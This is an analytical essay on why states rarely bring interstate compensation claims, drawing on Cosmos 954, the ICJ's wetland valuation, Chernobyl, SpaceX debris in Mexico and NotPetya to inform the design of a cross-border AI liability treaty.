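A payment between governments may also do little for the victims. Uganda paid the first of five $65 million instalments in September 2022 (Africanews, *Uganda pays DRC 65m in first installment of war reparations*, 2022). Four years later, Congo's justice ministry launched a first phase of collective reparations worth $120 million, with $30 million for public projects in each of four provinces (Radio Okapi, *RDC : une première phase de réparations de 120 millions USD lancée*, 2026). A few weeks earlier, Justice Info's *The scandal of victims’ funds in DRC* (2026) had reported accusations of massive embezzlement at the fund that receives Uganda's money. In Ecuador, the secrecy of the settlement angered people affected by the spraying, who had not been told how or when the government would invest the $15 million,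 according to the news agency IPS, which obtained a copy of the agreement (*Ecuador-Colombia Settlement Won’t End Spraying*, 2013).

### How the Court valued a damaged wetland

The International Court of Justice first decided a claim for environmental damage in 2018, in *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area*. Nicaragua had dug channels through an internationally protected wetland that the Court later held to be Costa Rican. The two governments agreed that the works had affected 6.19 hectares and that environmental damage should be compensated, but Costa Rica's valuation of the wetland's losses was at least eighty times Nicaragua's.

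Costa Rica asked for about $2.82 million for the loss of six things that the wetland had provided: timber, other raw materials, carbon storage and clean air, protection against natural hazards, fertile soil and habitat for wildlife. It valued the timber at market prices. Several of the others have no market price, so it borrowed values from studies of other ecosystems, including research in Belize, Thailand and Mexico for hazard protection. It assumed that everything would take 50 years to recover and discounted the losses at 4 per cent a year.

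Nicaragua valued the damage at the cost of protecting an equivalent piece of land until the damaged one recovered. Costa Rica pays landowners about $309 per hectare per year to conserve habitat, or about $1,913 a year for 6.19 hectares. Nicaragua's lower estimate was $27,034, the present value of 20 such payments, with the first due at once and the rest discounted at 4 per cent. Its higher estimate, for a 30-year recovery, was $34,987.

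The Court rejected both. The $309 compensates landowners for giving up other uses of their land, so it does not measure what a protected wetland is worth. Costa Rica's single 50-year recovery period was wrong because trees, soil and wildlife recover at different speeds, and there was no clear evidence of the wetland's condition before the digging. The Court also found that Costa Rica had not proved any loss of hazard protection or erosion control.

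International law prescribes no method for valuing such damage, so the Court made an "overall assessment" of the four remaining losses. It started from Nicaragua's fallback calculation, which applied Costa Rica's method with corrections and came to $84,296. The Court thought this was too low because the calculation assumed that the loss of raw materials would end after a year, gave too little weight to wildlife habitat in a protected wetland, and treated the loss of carbon storage as a one-time loss, although the trees would have kept absorbing carbon every year. It raised the total to $120,000 without saying how much of the $35,704 increase was due to each point, and awarded another $2,708 for restoration.

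This approach lets a claimant recover something when exact proof is impossible, and the Court relied on the Trail Smelter award for that principle. But nobody could have worked out the $120,000 in advance, and the figure would do little to help an insurer price the risk of a similar accident. Some of the harm an AI system might do abroad would be at least as hard to value. Public trust in a payment network, for example, has no market price, and few governments measure it before an accident.

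The Court was more generous with well-documented expenses. Costa Rica claimed $195,671 for building a dyke across one of the channels to prevent further harm and for flights to check on it, and the Court awarded 95 per cent. This included the cost of leftover building materials, because bringing extra to a remote site was a reasonable precaution. Costa Rica recovered only 27 per cent of the $80,926 it claimed for monitoring the area during the first months of the dispute. The Court refused to award compensation for officials' regular salaries, but allowed the cost of hiring a private helicopter for the dyke.

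Almost forty years earlier, Canada had left ordinary salaries out of its Cosmos 954 claim for the same reason, and its caution now has judicial support. The dyke award also helps claimants who spend money on preventing damage, an area where Canada's case was weak. But Nicaragua had already harmed the wetland, and the Court had authorised Costa Rica's protective work in advance. A government that acted on a warning, before any harm, would still have to argue for its costs without a clear precedent.

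### How many events could have led to a claim

The one formal claim under the Space Liability Convention should be compared with the number of times a state could have made one. Schwartz and Berlin quote a July 1979 count from the Globe and Mail, according to which people had recovered pieces of missiles, rockets and satellites on another country's territory at least 45 times. One claim out of 45 is about 2 per cent, which makes governments look very reluctant to claim.

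That percentage is misleading because most of the debris hurt nobody. The only casualty the newspaper knew of was a Cuban cow, killed by American fragments in 1960. Fidel Castro called it further proof of "Yankee aggression", and 300 students marched on the US embassy to demand compensation, but Schwartz and Berlin found no sign of an official claim. The Convention did not exist until 1972. Before Skylab fell on Australia, NASA's general counsel announced that the United States would pay for any damage, but nobody reported any and Australia made no claim.

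Two of the later incidents probably fell outside the Convention. *To Boldly Go Where No Law Has Gone Before* (Perry, 2025) mentions a satellite that crashed on a farm, a rocket fragment that fell on a village, and a device from the International Space Station that hit a family's house. The farm was in Michigan and the house in Florida, so the victims were presumably nationals of a launching state, whom the Convention does not protect.

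Two recent African cases, described in Arnold Agaba's *Space Object Liability Beyond the Space Treaties* (McGill University, 2025), are closer to what the Convention's drafters had in mind. In May 2023, debris fell on western Uganda and damaged property. Investigators concluded in November 2024 that it most likely came from SpaceX. Uganda could not claim under the Liability Convention because it had not joined. In December 2024, part of a rocket fell on southern Kenya, which had joined. The press attributed it to India's space agency, but the Kenyan authorities had not yet named the launching state when Agaba wrote. He still knew of no state claim other than Canada's.

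Only a few of the dozens of landings caused any damage, and even fewer involved a known launching state and two governments bound by the treaty. Canada's claim may be one out of two or three real opportunities. With so few opportunities, the space record is not evidence that governments ignore a treaty they could easily use.

Outside space, states have sometimes made no claim even after serious pollution crossed a border, though nobody keeps a full register of such cases. No state claimed against the Soviet Union after Chernobyl contaminated more than twenty countries. In 2005, an explosion at a chemical plant in the Chinese city of Jilin polluted a river that flows into Russia. The two governments discussed compensation, and in 2008 they signed an agreement on managing their shared waters.

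### Four explanations for a low count

The expected number of claims is the number of risky activities, multiplied by the chance that each one does serious harm abroad, multiplied by the chance that the injured state claims. Suppose there are 1,000 launches, one in a hundred does serious harm abroad, and half of the injured states claim. The expected number of claims is then five. If a liability treaty made launches ten times safer, that number would fall to 0.5. It would also fall to 0.5 if launches stayed just as dangerous but only one injured state in twenty claimed. A low number of claims therefore can't, on its own, show whether launches are safe or injured states rarely claim.

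One possible explanation is that there was little harm to claim for. If so, serious accidents should still produce claims. Space fits this reasonably well, because oceans cover most of the planet, people live on a small part of the land, and much of what re-enters burns up. Chernobyl does not fit, because it was a serious accident and led to no claims between states.

**Quiet settlement.** Governments can settle without a formal claim, as the Bikini payment shows. Any payments should appear in treaty collections, foreign ministry archives or national budgets. Ecuador and Colombia kept their settlement terms from the people affected even though Ecuador had sued in open court, so a deal made before any lawsuit would be even easier to hide. Archives could reveal how many such deals there have been. Large sums are hard to keep out of a national budget for decades, so quiet settlement explains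 missing small claims better than missing large ones.

**Claims not worth making.** The table gives this explanation a good deal of support. Costa Rica litigated for more than seven years and received less than $380,000. Under the Court's usual rule each side pays its own costs, and in 2022 the judges refused Congo's request for an exception. Costa Rica also won a ruling that the disputed land was its own, which was surely worth more to it than the money. If poor returns deter claimants, we would expect governments to claim more often when they want something besides compensation, or when a tribunal can bind the other side. Internal advice to ministers would be the best evidence, but governments seldom publish it.

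The treaty may be rarely used because it prevents accidents. A government that knows it must pay for an accident would take more care, so fewer accidents would happen and nobody would need to claim. Even if nobody ever claims, liability could influence the design of a satellite or a government's decision to license a launch. A drafter should take this explanation seriously, because a treaty that prevents harm is better than one that compensates for it.

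Prevention can explain why there were few accidents, but not why injured states did not claim after the accidents that did happen. Testing whether the treaty prevented accidents would require the number of harmful re-entries per launch before and after 1972, and some way to separate the treaty's effect from that of better engineering. Records showing that engineers or licensing officials changed a design because of liability would be even stronger evidence. The 1979 count of 45 recoveries could serve as a baseline for the re-entry count, but it covers landings of every kind, most of them harmless.

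The limited evidence gives only weak support to the theory that liability deters harm. The American promise to pay for damage from Skylab suggests that officials took their liability seriously, but the station still came down out of control. Nicaragua's conduct fits the theory less well. In 2011, the Court ordered both countries to keep their personnel out of the disputed wetland, but Nicaragua dug two more channels there while Costa Rica's lawsuit was pending. The Court also held that compensation should not punish, which limits its power to deter when the damage is cheap and the activity is valuable. Colombia did agree to keep its planes away from the border, but it did so to end a lawsuit, so it was the claim that prevented further harm.

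An AI treaty with no claims after ten years would be just as hard to interpret. Its members would need a record of cross-border incidents to know whether the treaty had worked or states had just not used it.

### Systems that states and investors do use

Governments do bring legal cases against each other in other areas. Members of the World Trade Organization have filed more than 600 complaints since 1995. Foreign investors have brought more than 1,300 known claims against states under investment treaties, most of them since 2000.

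Part of the difference is opportunity, since a tariff costs exporters money every day, while satellites rarely cause damage. The remedy also differs. A government that wins a trade case can ask for permission to retaliate if the other side refuses to withdraw the measure, so the benefit is future sales. A claim for a past accident can bring only a one-off payment.

The procedures for trade and investment disputes also make claiming more worthwhile. A government accused of breaking trade rules cannot stop the World Trade Organization from setting up a panel to hear the case. An investor can start a claim without its own government's help, and can ask national courts to enforce an award against the state's commercial assets. Under the Space Liability Convention, by contrast, victims depend on a government to claim for them, and the claims commission can only recommend a sum unless both states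 have agreed to be bound.

Trade disputes also provide a rough test of how much binding decisions matter. Since December 2019, the World Trade Organization's appeal body has lacked the judges to hear cases, so a losing government can stop a ruling from becoming binding by appealing it. New complaints fell from nearly 40 in 2018 to about five in 2020, and stayed low for several years. The comparison is imperfect, because disputes over American steel tariffs inflated the 2018 figure and the pandemic disrupted 2020. Even so, these governments had long experience of suing one another and still had many tariffs to challenge, so a fall of that size suggests that they file fewer claims when the other side can block the result.

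## How a government decides whether to claim

A government that brings an interstate claim spends its own money and goodwill to recover losses that mostly fell on other people, such as farmers or fishermen. Foreign ministries rarely calculate whether this is worthwhile, but writing the decision as a sum still helps show which part of it stops claims and which treaty terms might change the result.

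### The sum

A claim is worth making if the expected payment is larger than the costs:

p × A > L + R + C

What is left over must also be larger than V, the value of the best alternative.

- p is the chance that the other government pays. It combines the chance that this government settles or accepts a binding decision with the chance that the evidence then succeeds.
- A is the amount the claimant could expect to receive, usually much less than its losses.
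- L is the legal cost, including experts and years of officials' time.
- R is the damage to relations, measured as the most the ministry would pay to avoid the quarrel.
- C is the cost of the precedent, meaning what the claimant may later have to pay when someone uses its own arguments against it.
- V is what the government would gain by doing something else, such as negotiating new safety rules.

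To take an example with invented numbers, suppose an AI system run by a developer in one country blacks out part of a neighbour's power grid. The neighbour loses $200 million, and its lawyers think it could recover $80 million. They estimate a 50 per cent chance that the other government settles or accepts a binding decision, and a 60 per cent chance that the evidence proves the claim. The chance of payment, p, is therefore 30 per cent, and the expected payment is $24 million.

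Legal costs would be $8 million, and the ministry would pay $10 million to avoid the quarrel. Because the neighbour has AI developers of its own, the ministry thinks a successful claim would add five percentage points to the chance of having to pay a similar $80 million itself, an expected cost of $4 million. That leaves a surplus of $2 million. The other government offers to share incident reports and to make its developer pay for better protection of the grid. The ministry values this offer at $9 million, so it accepts and does not claim.

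The table shows how two treaty terms would change a government's decision about whether to claim, one that removes the need to prove fault and one that makes a tribunal's ruling binding.

| Invented figures, $ million | No treaty | No proof of fault | Binding tribunal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a settlement or binding decision | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Chance that the evidence succeeds | 60% | 75% | 60% |
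| Chance of payment (p) | 30% | 37.5% | 54% |
| Expected payment (p × A) | 24 | 30 | 43.2 |
| Costs (L + R + C) | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Surplus | 2 | 8 | 21.2 |
| Best alternative (V) | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Does the ministry claim? | No | No | Yes |

The result depends on the numbers. If the alternative were worth only $5 million, removing the need to prove fault would be enough to make the ministry claim. But liability without fault improves the claimant's odds only if somebody is willing to decide the case or settle it.

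The victims of the blackout, however, would receive the money and bear almost none of the costs, so they would want the government to claim in all three columns. A treaty that lets only governments claim will produce fewer claims than victims want, even if every ministry acts sensibly.

On balance, these considerations favored Canada's claim over Cosmos 954. Canada could document its expenses, the Soviet Union had acknowledged that the satellite was its own, and both governments had joined a treaty that did not require proof of fault. Because the two countries were Cold War opponents, a claim put less goodwill at risk than it would have between close trading partners. Canada had few objects in orbit and none with reactors, so the precedent was unlikely to hurt it. It also had no good alternative, since it had already paid for the search.

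### Chernobyl

On 28 April 1986, a radiation alarm at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear power station led engineers to contamination from outside the plant. That evening the Soviet Union announced an accident at its Chernobyl plant in Ukraine, almost three days after the reactor had exploded.

Farmers and herders suffered most of the measurable losses abroad. Britain restricted the movement and sale of sheep on nearly 10,000 farms and lifted the last restrictions only in 2012. Swedish inspectors condemned most of the reindeer slaughtered in the first season. West Germany paid several hundred million marks to its own growers and traders. The European Community suspended imports of fresh food from much of Eastern Europe, so the Soviet Union's allies also lost export income.

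Britain and Sweden reserved the right to claim compensation from the Soviet Union, but no state made a claim.

No treaty obliged the Soviet Union to pay. It had joined neither of the two conventions on nuclear liability, one for Western Europe and one open to the whole world. It had joined the 1979 convention on long-range air pollution, but the negotiators of that treaty had added a footnote saying that it contained no rule on state liability for damage. Claimants would have had to rely on the customary no-harm rule and show that the Soviet Union had been careless.

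Chernobyl is a poor example of claims failing because nobody could prove fault. Carelessness is usually hard to show, but here it would have been fairly easy. In August 1986, Soviet experts told an International Atomic Energy Agency meeting in Vienna that the operators had disabled safety systems and broken their own procedures. The late Soviet warning would also have helped a claimant.

The amount would have been harder to establish. Many of the losses came from precautions, such as destroying food, and Soviet officials maintained that foreign governments had overreacted. Moscow proposed that states should be liable for the harm they caused by imposing unjustified restrictions after a nuclear accident. Soviet lawyers could also have pointed to inconsistencies in the claimants' own rules. West Germany's federal government advised a limit of 500 becquerels of radioactive iodine per litre of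 milk (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second), while the state of Hesse set its limit at 20. A dairy farmer in Hesse could therefore lose milk that could be sold elsewhere in West Germany.

A claim would also have damaged relations when Western governments wanted arms agreements with Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, and wanted his engineers to keep talking about what had gone wrong. Sweden's government reasoned that the customary rules were complicated and disputed, and that it should concentrate on preventing the next accident.

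Reciprocity is the most common explanation for why states did not claim. A state with dangerous plants of its own has reason to avoid setting a precedent that such states must pay for cross-border harm. Britain, France, West Germany and Sweden all ran nuclear power stations, and Britain was discharging radioactive waste into the Irish Sea from its reprocessing plant at Sellafield. Under such a precedent, they could have had to pay more than they hoped to recover.

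But Austria, Denmark, Norway and Ireland had no nuclear power stations, and they did not claim either. Ireland had been complaining about Sellafield for years, so a precedent against the Soviet Union would have been useful to it. Reciprocity may explain Britain's silence but not Ireland's. No court or tribunal could hear a case from any of these countries, including Britain, unless Moscow agreed.

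Governments affected by the Chernobyl fallout paid their own farmers and negotiated instead of claiming compensation from the Soviet Union. By the end of September 1986, five months after the accident, governments had adopted two conventions, one requiring a state to give warning of a nuclear accident that might affect others and one on emergency assistance. Neither deals with compensation. Over the following decades, more than forty countries paid into funds to make the site safe. The steel arch that engineers slid over the ruined reactor in 2016 cost about €1.5 billion, and much of the money came from states that the fallout had reached. The Soviet Union, against which they might have claimed, had dissolved in 1991.

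### Suing a state that has not agreed to it

The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have consented. They can agree to submit a particular dispute, or they may both have joined a treaty that sends disputes about it to the Court. A state can also declare in advance that it accepts the Court's jurisdiction in general, but the declaration applies only towards states that have made one too. Just over seventy of the UN's 193 members have done so, many with long lists of exceptions.

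The Soviet Union never accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. In the 1950s, the United States filed several cases against it over attacks on American aircraft, and the Court removed each one from its list because Moscow would not consent to the case. The Court would have removed a British or Swedish case over Chernobyl for the same reason.

Costa Rica could sue Nicaragua, and Ecuador could sue Colombia, because both defendants had accepted the Court's jurisdiction years earlier, partly through the Pact of Bogotá, a 1948 Latin American treaty on settling disputes. The sums the Court has awarded therefore come mostly from an unusual group of defendants, those that had accepted its jurisdiction before the other state sued. The exception is Albania, which accepted it by letter in 1947, after Britain had filed its case.

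Governments can also withdraw their consent, and some have done so after being sued, to avoid further cases. France withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand sued it over nuclear tests. The United States announced its withdrawal in 1985, after the Court decided to hear Nicaragua's case about American support for rebels there. Colombia left the Pact of Bogotá in 2012, days after losing a maritime dispute with Nicaragua.

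Neither the United States nor China has a declaration in force accepting the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. A country harmed by an AI system from an American or Chinese developer could not take either government to the Court without its agreement, so an AI liability treaty would need its own clause allowing a tribunal to hear the claim and issue a binding decision. Under the Space Liability Convention, a decision is binding only if the launching state has agreed to be bound.

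### Mexico and SpaceX

SpaceX launches Starship, the largest rocket ever built, from Starbase on the Texas coast. Since May 2025, debris has repeatedly washed up at Playa Bagdad, a beach and fishing village a few miles south in the Mexican state of Tamaulipas.

On 25 June 2025, a week after a Starship exploded during a ground test, the Mexican president, Claudia Sheinbaum, said her government was studying which international laws SpaceX had broken so that it could file "the necessary lawsuits" (AFP, *Mexico president threatens to sue over SpaceX rocket debris*, 2025).

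The first penalty Mexico announced against SpaceX was for how the company had tried to recover its debris. In July, the head of the Mexican navy said the government would sanction SpaceX because a platform the company had hired to recover sunken rocket parts had worked in Mexican waters without the right permits. The navy had not yet decided what the sanction would be, according to *Mexico Sanctions SpaceX for Unauthorized Activities* (Galeana, 2025). The environmental damage was still being studied, and Sheinbaum promised to present the study soon.

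Mexico's foreign ministry did take the legal position that the United States is liable under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty for all damage from its launches, according to *Caught between Trump and Musk's rockets, a Mexican village despairs*, a Washington Post article (McCoy, 2026). The treaty, which covers space activities generally, makes launching states liable but has no procedure for claims. A government also risks much less by telling a newspaper that another state is liable than by presenting that state with a claim.

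By 28 July 2026, Sheinbaum was prioritizing communication with Washington over a lawsuit, but *Lanzamiento de Space X* (Corona, 2026) reported that she would still consider suing if the launches caused environmental damage in Mexico. Her government wanted advance notice of launches and rules to keep the debris out.

On 13 November 2026, SpaceX launched another Starship, and its booster exploded over the Gulf of Mexico. More debris reached Playa Bagdad, and Profepa, Mexico's environmental enforcement agency, collected about 5.9 kilograms of it (Olvera Torres, *Mexico Requests Meeting with US to Regulate SpaceX Flights and Airspace Use*, 2026). SpaceX replied that its partners had found very little debris and that it was "not clearly from SpaceX operations" (Dominican Republic Post, *Mexico seeks US talks about suspected SpaceX debris*, 2026, reprinted from Al Jazeera).

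On 26 November, Sheinbaum asked for a meeting between the two countries' aviation authorities to settle when and how often SpaceX may use Mexican airspace and whether the launch site should move. She left the separate question of the company's liability for the debris to Profepa. The agency has since drafted guidelines that would require space companies to monitor the environment before, during and after each launch and to remove their debris from Mexico. It planned to present them to a working group of government bodies on 4 December, according to Xinhua's *Mexico mulls rules to clean up post-launch debris* (2026).

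Mexico does not appear to have made a claim under the 1972 Convention. On 28 November 2026, the newspaper Cuarto Poder reported that researchers at the Universidad Iberoamericana had noted that Mexico could use it, since both countries are parties. Five days later, according to HOY Tamaulipas' *Profepa analiza el impacto de residuos de SpaceX frente a Tamaulipas* (2026), President Sheinbaum was still waiting for Profepa's findings before deciding what to ask of SpaceX and whether to impose sanctions. Mexico may have made a claim in a confidential diplomatic note, but that would fit poorly with her public statements.

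### Why absolute liability was not enough

The United States is clearly a launching state, because the rockets take off from Texas. Mexico would not have to prove that SpaceX or the American regulator had been careless. Mexico's formal legal position is stronger than any state's was after Chernobyl.

Most of the remaining difficulty is linking the damage to the launches. Fishermen at Playa Bagdad say the fish have gone, and a local conservation group blames the launches for the deaths of turtles and dolphins. But McCoy found that nobody had yet shown that the launches caused the loss of fish, that overfishing is common in the region, and that scientists thought finding a link could take years. One fisherman went into American waters because he could no longer earn a living at home, and spent five months in an American prison for it. The launches may well have led to his loss, but a tribunal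 would probably find it too remote to compensate.

*Mexico challenges SpaceX airspace use as debris hits coast* (YAC News, 2026) reports that the Mexican government finished its study of the debris in July 2025 but has withheld it, and that Profepa has classified its files on SpaceX. YAC News is a campaigning outlet, so its account needs some caution. If the account is right, the study may have found too little to support a claim, or the government may be saving the study for the negotiations.

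Mexico could easily document the cost of collecting the debris from the beach, but that cost is small and the Convention does not expressly cover it. Cuarto Poder reports that about two tonnes have been recovered since 2024. That is far more than the 65 kilograms Canada found, but unlike Canada's fragments, it is not radioactive. SpaceX says tests show that its materials pose no chemical, biological or toxicological risk, though it has not published the tests.

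The Convention might not apply to all of the debris either. It covers attempted launches but does not mention ground tests, such as the one that ended in an explosion in June 2025. Sheinbaum says the latest debris fell on the American side and drifted south, so Mexico would have to show first that a rocket part crossed the border and then that it did harm.

The Convention also sets a one-year deadline for claims, so a government that chooses negotiation as the friendlier option can lose its right to claim while it negotiates. Mexico's right to claim for debris from May and June 2025 had probably expired by the time Sheinbaum explained her preference for communication in July 2026. Mexico may still have an argument under the 1967 treaty, which sets no deadline and which its foreign ministry has relied on, but the United States could answer that the later and more detailed Convention replaces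 that treaty. Mexico has until about November 2027 to claim for the launch of 13 November 2026. It could meet that deadline as Canada did, by filing a short claim and sending the figures later.

The other considerations also weigh against claiming. The United States buys roughly four-fifths of Mexico's exports, so a quarrel could cost Mexico far more than any likely payment. Mexico sends few objects into space and has little to fear from a precedent about rockets, but it does send pollution north. Sewage from Tijuana has closed beaches near San Diego for years, and the two governments signed a new agreement about it in July 2025. If Mexico demanded compensation for what the sea carries across the border, it would invite a similar demand from the United States. The Convention covers only space objects, so this risk is more political than legal, but a foreign ministry still has to consider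 it.

### Bargaining instead of claiming

Mexico's choice would not surprise economists. Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if the two sides of a dispute about harm can bargain easily, they will agree on whatever does the least total damage, whoever is legally in the right. Suppose smoke costs one country $10 million a year and a filter would cost the other country $4 million. Both gain if the first country pays the second $6 million to install the filter. The law decides who pays for the filter, but it gets built either way.

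Usually no court can make a polluting state pay for the harm it does to another, so the victim often pays to reduce the pollution. French potash mines put salt into the Rhine for decades, which harmed Dutch growers and waterworks downstream. In 1976 the states along the river agreed to share the cost of keeping some of the salt out. The Netherlands, the main victim, took the largest share, 34 per cent, while France and West Germany took 30 per cent each and Switzerland 6. The economist Karl-Göran Mäler calculated in 1989 that the cheapest joint plan for cutting Europe's sulphur pollution would leave Britain worse off, so Britain would have had no reason to join unless others paid it.

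Paying for abatement has two advantages over a claim. It deals with future harm, which is often larger than the harm already done, and it requires no proof of past losses. But it does not always work. In 1990 Norway pledged 300 million kroner to modernise a Soviet nickel smelter whose sulphur was killing forests near the border. The modernisation Norway wanted never happened, and the smelter went on polluting until its Russian owner closed it in 2020. Paying polluters also gives them a reason to exaggerate how much they would pollute without the money.

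The more serious objection is that, without an enforceable right to compensation, bargaining tends to favour strong states, because the outcome depends on what each side can offer or threaten. The Netherlands and Norway could afford to pay their neighbours to pollute less, but the fishermen of Playa Bagdad can't pay SpaceX to launch from somewhere else, and a poor country could not pay a foreign AI developer to make its systems safer.

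Mexico can bargain with access to its airspace. SpaceX has applied to the American aviation regulator to raise its limit at Starbase from 25 launches a year to 456. YAC News reports that the regulator has already approved return routes for Starship across Mexico, assuming that Mexico will close its airspace when they are in use. Permission to fly 456 times a year is worth far more than compensation for a few kilograms of debris, and Mexico can refuse it without proving anything. Sheinbaum's request for airspace talks looks like the better use of her government's time, provided she also files a claim before the deadline.

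For AI, the nearest equivalent to airspace is market access. A large economy can threaten to shut out a developer whose system has done harm, for example through national laws that apply to foreign companies. A small economy has much less leverage, and a quarrel with the developer's home state would hurt it more.

A right to compensation can help such a country get a better settlement even if it never makes a claim. Without a treaty, the neighbour in the invented example would reject any offer worth less than $2 million, because a claim was worth that much to it. With a binding tribunal, it would accept no less than $21.2 million. The other government, facing an expected payment of $43.2 million plus its own legal bills, would have good reason to agree to that. A treaty could improve settlements for decades without anyone filing a claim, as long as both sides believed that the weaker one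 could file and win.

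## Naming the responsible state and proving the harm

A treaty strengthens a weaker country's bargaining position only if both sides think that country could prove its case. Canada had little trouble linking the Cosmos 954 debris to the Soviet Union, which soon admitted the satellite was its own. Proof is harder when two satellites collide, when malware spreads far beyond its target, or when someone in one country uses another country's AI system to attack a third.

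### A collision in orbit

On 10 February 2009, two satellites collided about 790 kilometres above Siberia at more than 11 kilometres per second. Iridium 33 was a working communications satellite owned by the American company Iridium. Cosmos 2251 was a Russian military satellite that had not worked since the 1990s. The collision destroyed both and left about 2,000 fragments large enough to track.

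The owners of the satellites were known. But under Article III of the Space Liability Convention, a launching state is liable for damage in orbit only if the damage was its fault or the fault of people for whom it is responsible, and the treaty does not define fault.

The United States could have argued that Russia was careless to leave a dead satellite in a busy orbit, where it would stay for decades. Russia could have answered that no rule required it to do anything else. The UN's guidelines on space debris date from 2007, fourteen years after the launch of Cosmos 2251, and they are voluntary.

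Russia could also have blamed Iridium, whose satellite was the only one of the two that could still steer, but that argument has problems too. A public forecast predicted that the satellites would miss each other by 584 metres and that other pairs would pass closer. An Iridium executive had said in 2007 that the company received about 400 warnings a week of objects due to come within five kilometres of its satellites. Moving satellites after every warning would soon use up their fuel.

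Neither the United States nor Russia made a claim after an Iridium satellite and a defunct Russian satellite collided in 2009, and Iridium replaced its satellite with a spare already in orbit. Before the accident, the US military did not routinely check most commercial satellites for possible collisions. It began to do so afterwards, so a claimant in a similar case today could argue that the other side had ignored a specific warning. The standard of care became clearer only because of the accident, and the same may happen with AI. The first country to claim under a fault-based AI treaty would probably have few settled standards to cite.

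The definition of a launching state can produce odd results. Russia was a launching state of both satellites in the collision, because it had also launched Iridium 33, on a Proton rocket from Kazakhstan. A third country whose satellite hit the debris could have named Russia as a launching state whichever satellite the fragment came from, but it would still have had to prove fault.

### When somebody else takes control

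Suppose a hacker takes over a French satellite and steers it into a Japanese one, and the wreckage kills people in Brazil. Under Article IV of the Convention, France and Japan are both liable to Brazil without proof of fault, and Brazil can demand the full amount from either. They then divide the cost according to their fault, or equally if nobody can establish it. Japan could therefore pay half even though its satellite was the one that was hit. The Convention has no exception for acts of third parties and doesn't make the hacker liable.

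Japan's own claim for its lost satellite would probably fail. Japan would have to show fault by France or by someone for whom France is responsible, and France is not responsible for an unknown hacker. Japan's best argument would be that the French operator had protected its own satellite badly.

Some lawyers want liability to follow control instead, as it does at sea, where a navy that captures a ship becomes responsible for it. That would be fairer to France and Japan but worse for Brazil, which would have to identify the hacker before it could claim from anyone. The same problem would arise much more often under an AI treaty, because people deliberately misuse AI systems far more often than they hijack satellites. If misuse by a third party were a complete defence, the treaty would exclude much of the harm that worries governments.

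On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that used the KA-SAT satellite, and operators in Germany lost remote control of about 5,800 wind turbines. The satellite was unharmed, so the Convention did not apply. The European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia that May, but none of them claimed compensation. They had responded in much the same way to the far more expensive NotPetya attack in 2017.

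### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, attackers hid malware in an update to M.E.Doc, a program that many Ukrainian businesses used to file their taxes. The malware, called NotPetya, spread through networks using stolen passwords and EternalBlue, a hacking tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and lost control of. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying. NotPetya reached other countries through the internal networks of multinational companies with offices in Ukraine.

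The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion, more than all the payments between governments listed earlier combined. The drug maker Merck put its losses at $1.4 billion in an insurance claim. The delivery company FedEx lost about $400 million, and the Danish shipping company Maersk, which had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers, lost up to $300 million. The malware also disrupted a hospital group in Pennsylvania.

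In February 2018, Britain, Denmark, the United States and several allies publicly blamed the Russian military for the NotPetya cyberattack. Russia denied it. The United States imposed sanctions in March 2018, and the European Union froze the assets of the military intelligence unit it held responsible in July 2020. In October 2020, American prosecutors charged six of the unit's officers, alleging that three of the American victims alone had lost nearly $1 billion. None of the six has stood trial, and no government demanded compensation from Russia.

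Attributing the attack to Russia would have been legally simple, because a state answers for the conduct of its own organs and military intelligence is plainly one of them. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) concludes that this holds even when the state's system chooses its actions without a human, although autonomy makes it harder to say which individual is to blame. So if a government's own AI system attacks a hospital abroad, it cannot avoid responsibility by showing that no officer selected the hospital.

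Proving the facts would have been harder, because some of the evidence presumably came from intelligence that governments don't want to show to a court. Sanctions let them act without revealing it. But the American indictment named the officers and described their work in detail, which suggests that lack of evidence was not the main reason governments didn't bring claims.

It was less clear which rule Russia had broken outside Ukraine. Britain's 2018 statement accused Russia of disregarding Ukrainian sovereignty. Three months later, Britain's attorney general said he did not think international law contained a separate rule of sovereignty that cyber operations could break. France and the Netherlands think it does. Under its view of the law, Britain would have struggled to explain what duty Russia had broken towards British companies.

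Russia could also have pointed to other causes. The malware relied partly on an American tool, and three months before the attack Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw that the tool exploited. No court had jurisdiction over a claim for damages unless Russia agreed.

Shareholders and insurers paid instead. Merck's insurers refused to cover its losses, citing a policy exclusion for hostile or warlike action, and the governments' public accusations against Russia helped their argument. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024. Publicly blaming a state can leave victims worse off if they have no way to claim from it, because their insurers may use the accusation as a reason not to pay.

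### Four states and one hospital

One government carried out NotPetya, whereas an AI accident may involve several parties, none of them a government. Suppose a developer trains a model in State A and rents data centres in State B to run it. A criminal in State C gets around the model's safeguards and uses it to break into the network of a hospital in State D and erase the records. The hospital cancels operations for two weeks, and two patients die after ambulances take them to hospitals further away.

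Parts of this have already happened. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, and threaten to publish it.

An AI treaty that copied the Space Liability Convention's definition of "launching state" would probably cover A, where the developer released the model, and B, which provided the facility. It would probably not cover C, because the criminal used an existing service, which is more like buying time on a satellite than ordering a launch. D could demand the full sum from either A or B.

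B's government would object that it only hosted data centres and didn't know what the model was doing. Developing countries made a similar objection after Bhopal. B may also be involved only by chance, because a developer can send each request to whichever data centre has spare capacity. The criminal's first command could run in B and the next in another country.

The developer's home state is a better choice, since its government can require tests before release. But developers can train a model in several countries or move their headquarters, much as shipowners register ships in countries with undemanding rules. A treaty that made only the home state liable would give developers and governments a reason to exploit this mobility.

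C is responsible if its own officials carried out or directed the attack. If the criminal acted alone, D would have to show that C knew of the attacks, or should have known, and failed to act.

Many real cases would involve more companies than this. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a freely available American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the company's own liability is fairly clear, but it is unsettled whether the American developer is liable too. Tran thinks such harms are a normal result of the way companies build and sell AI across borders, and expects them to become more frequent.

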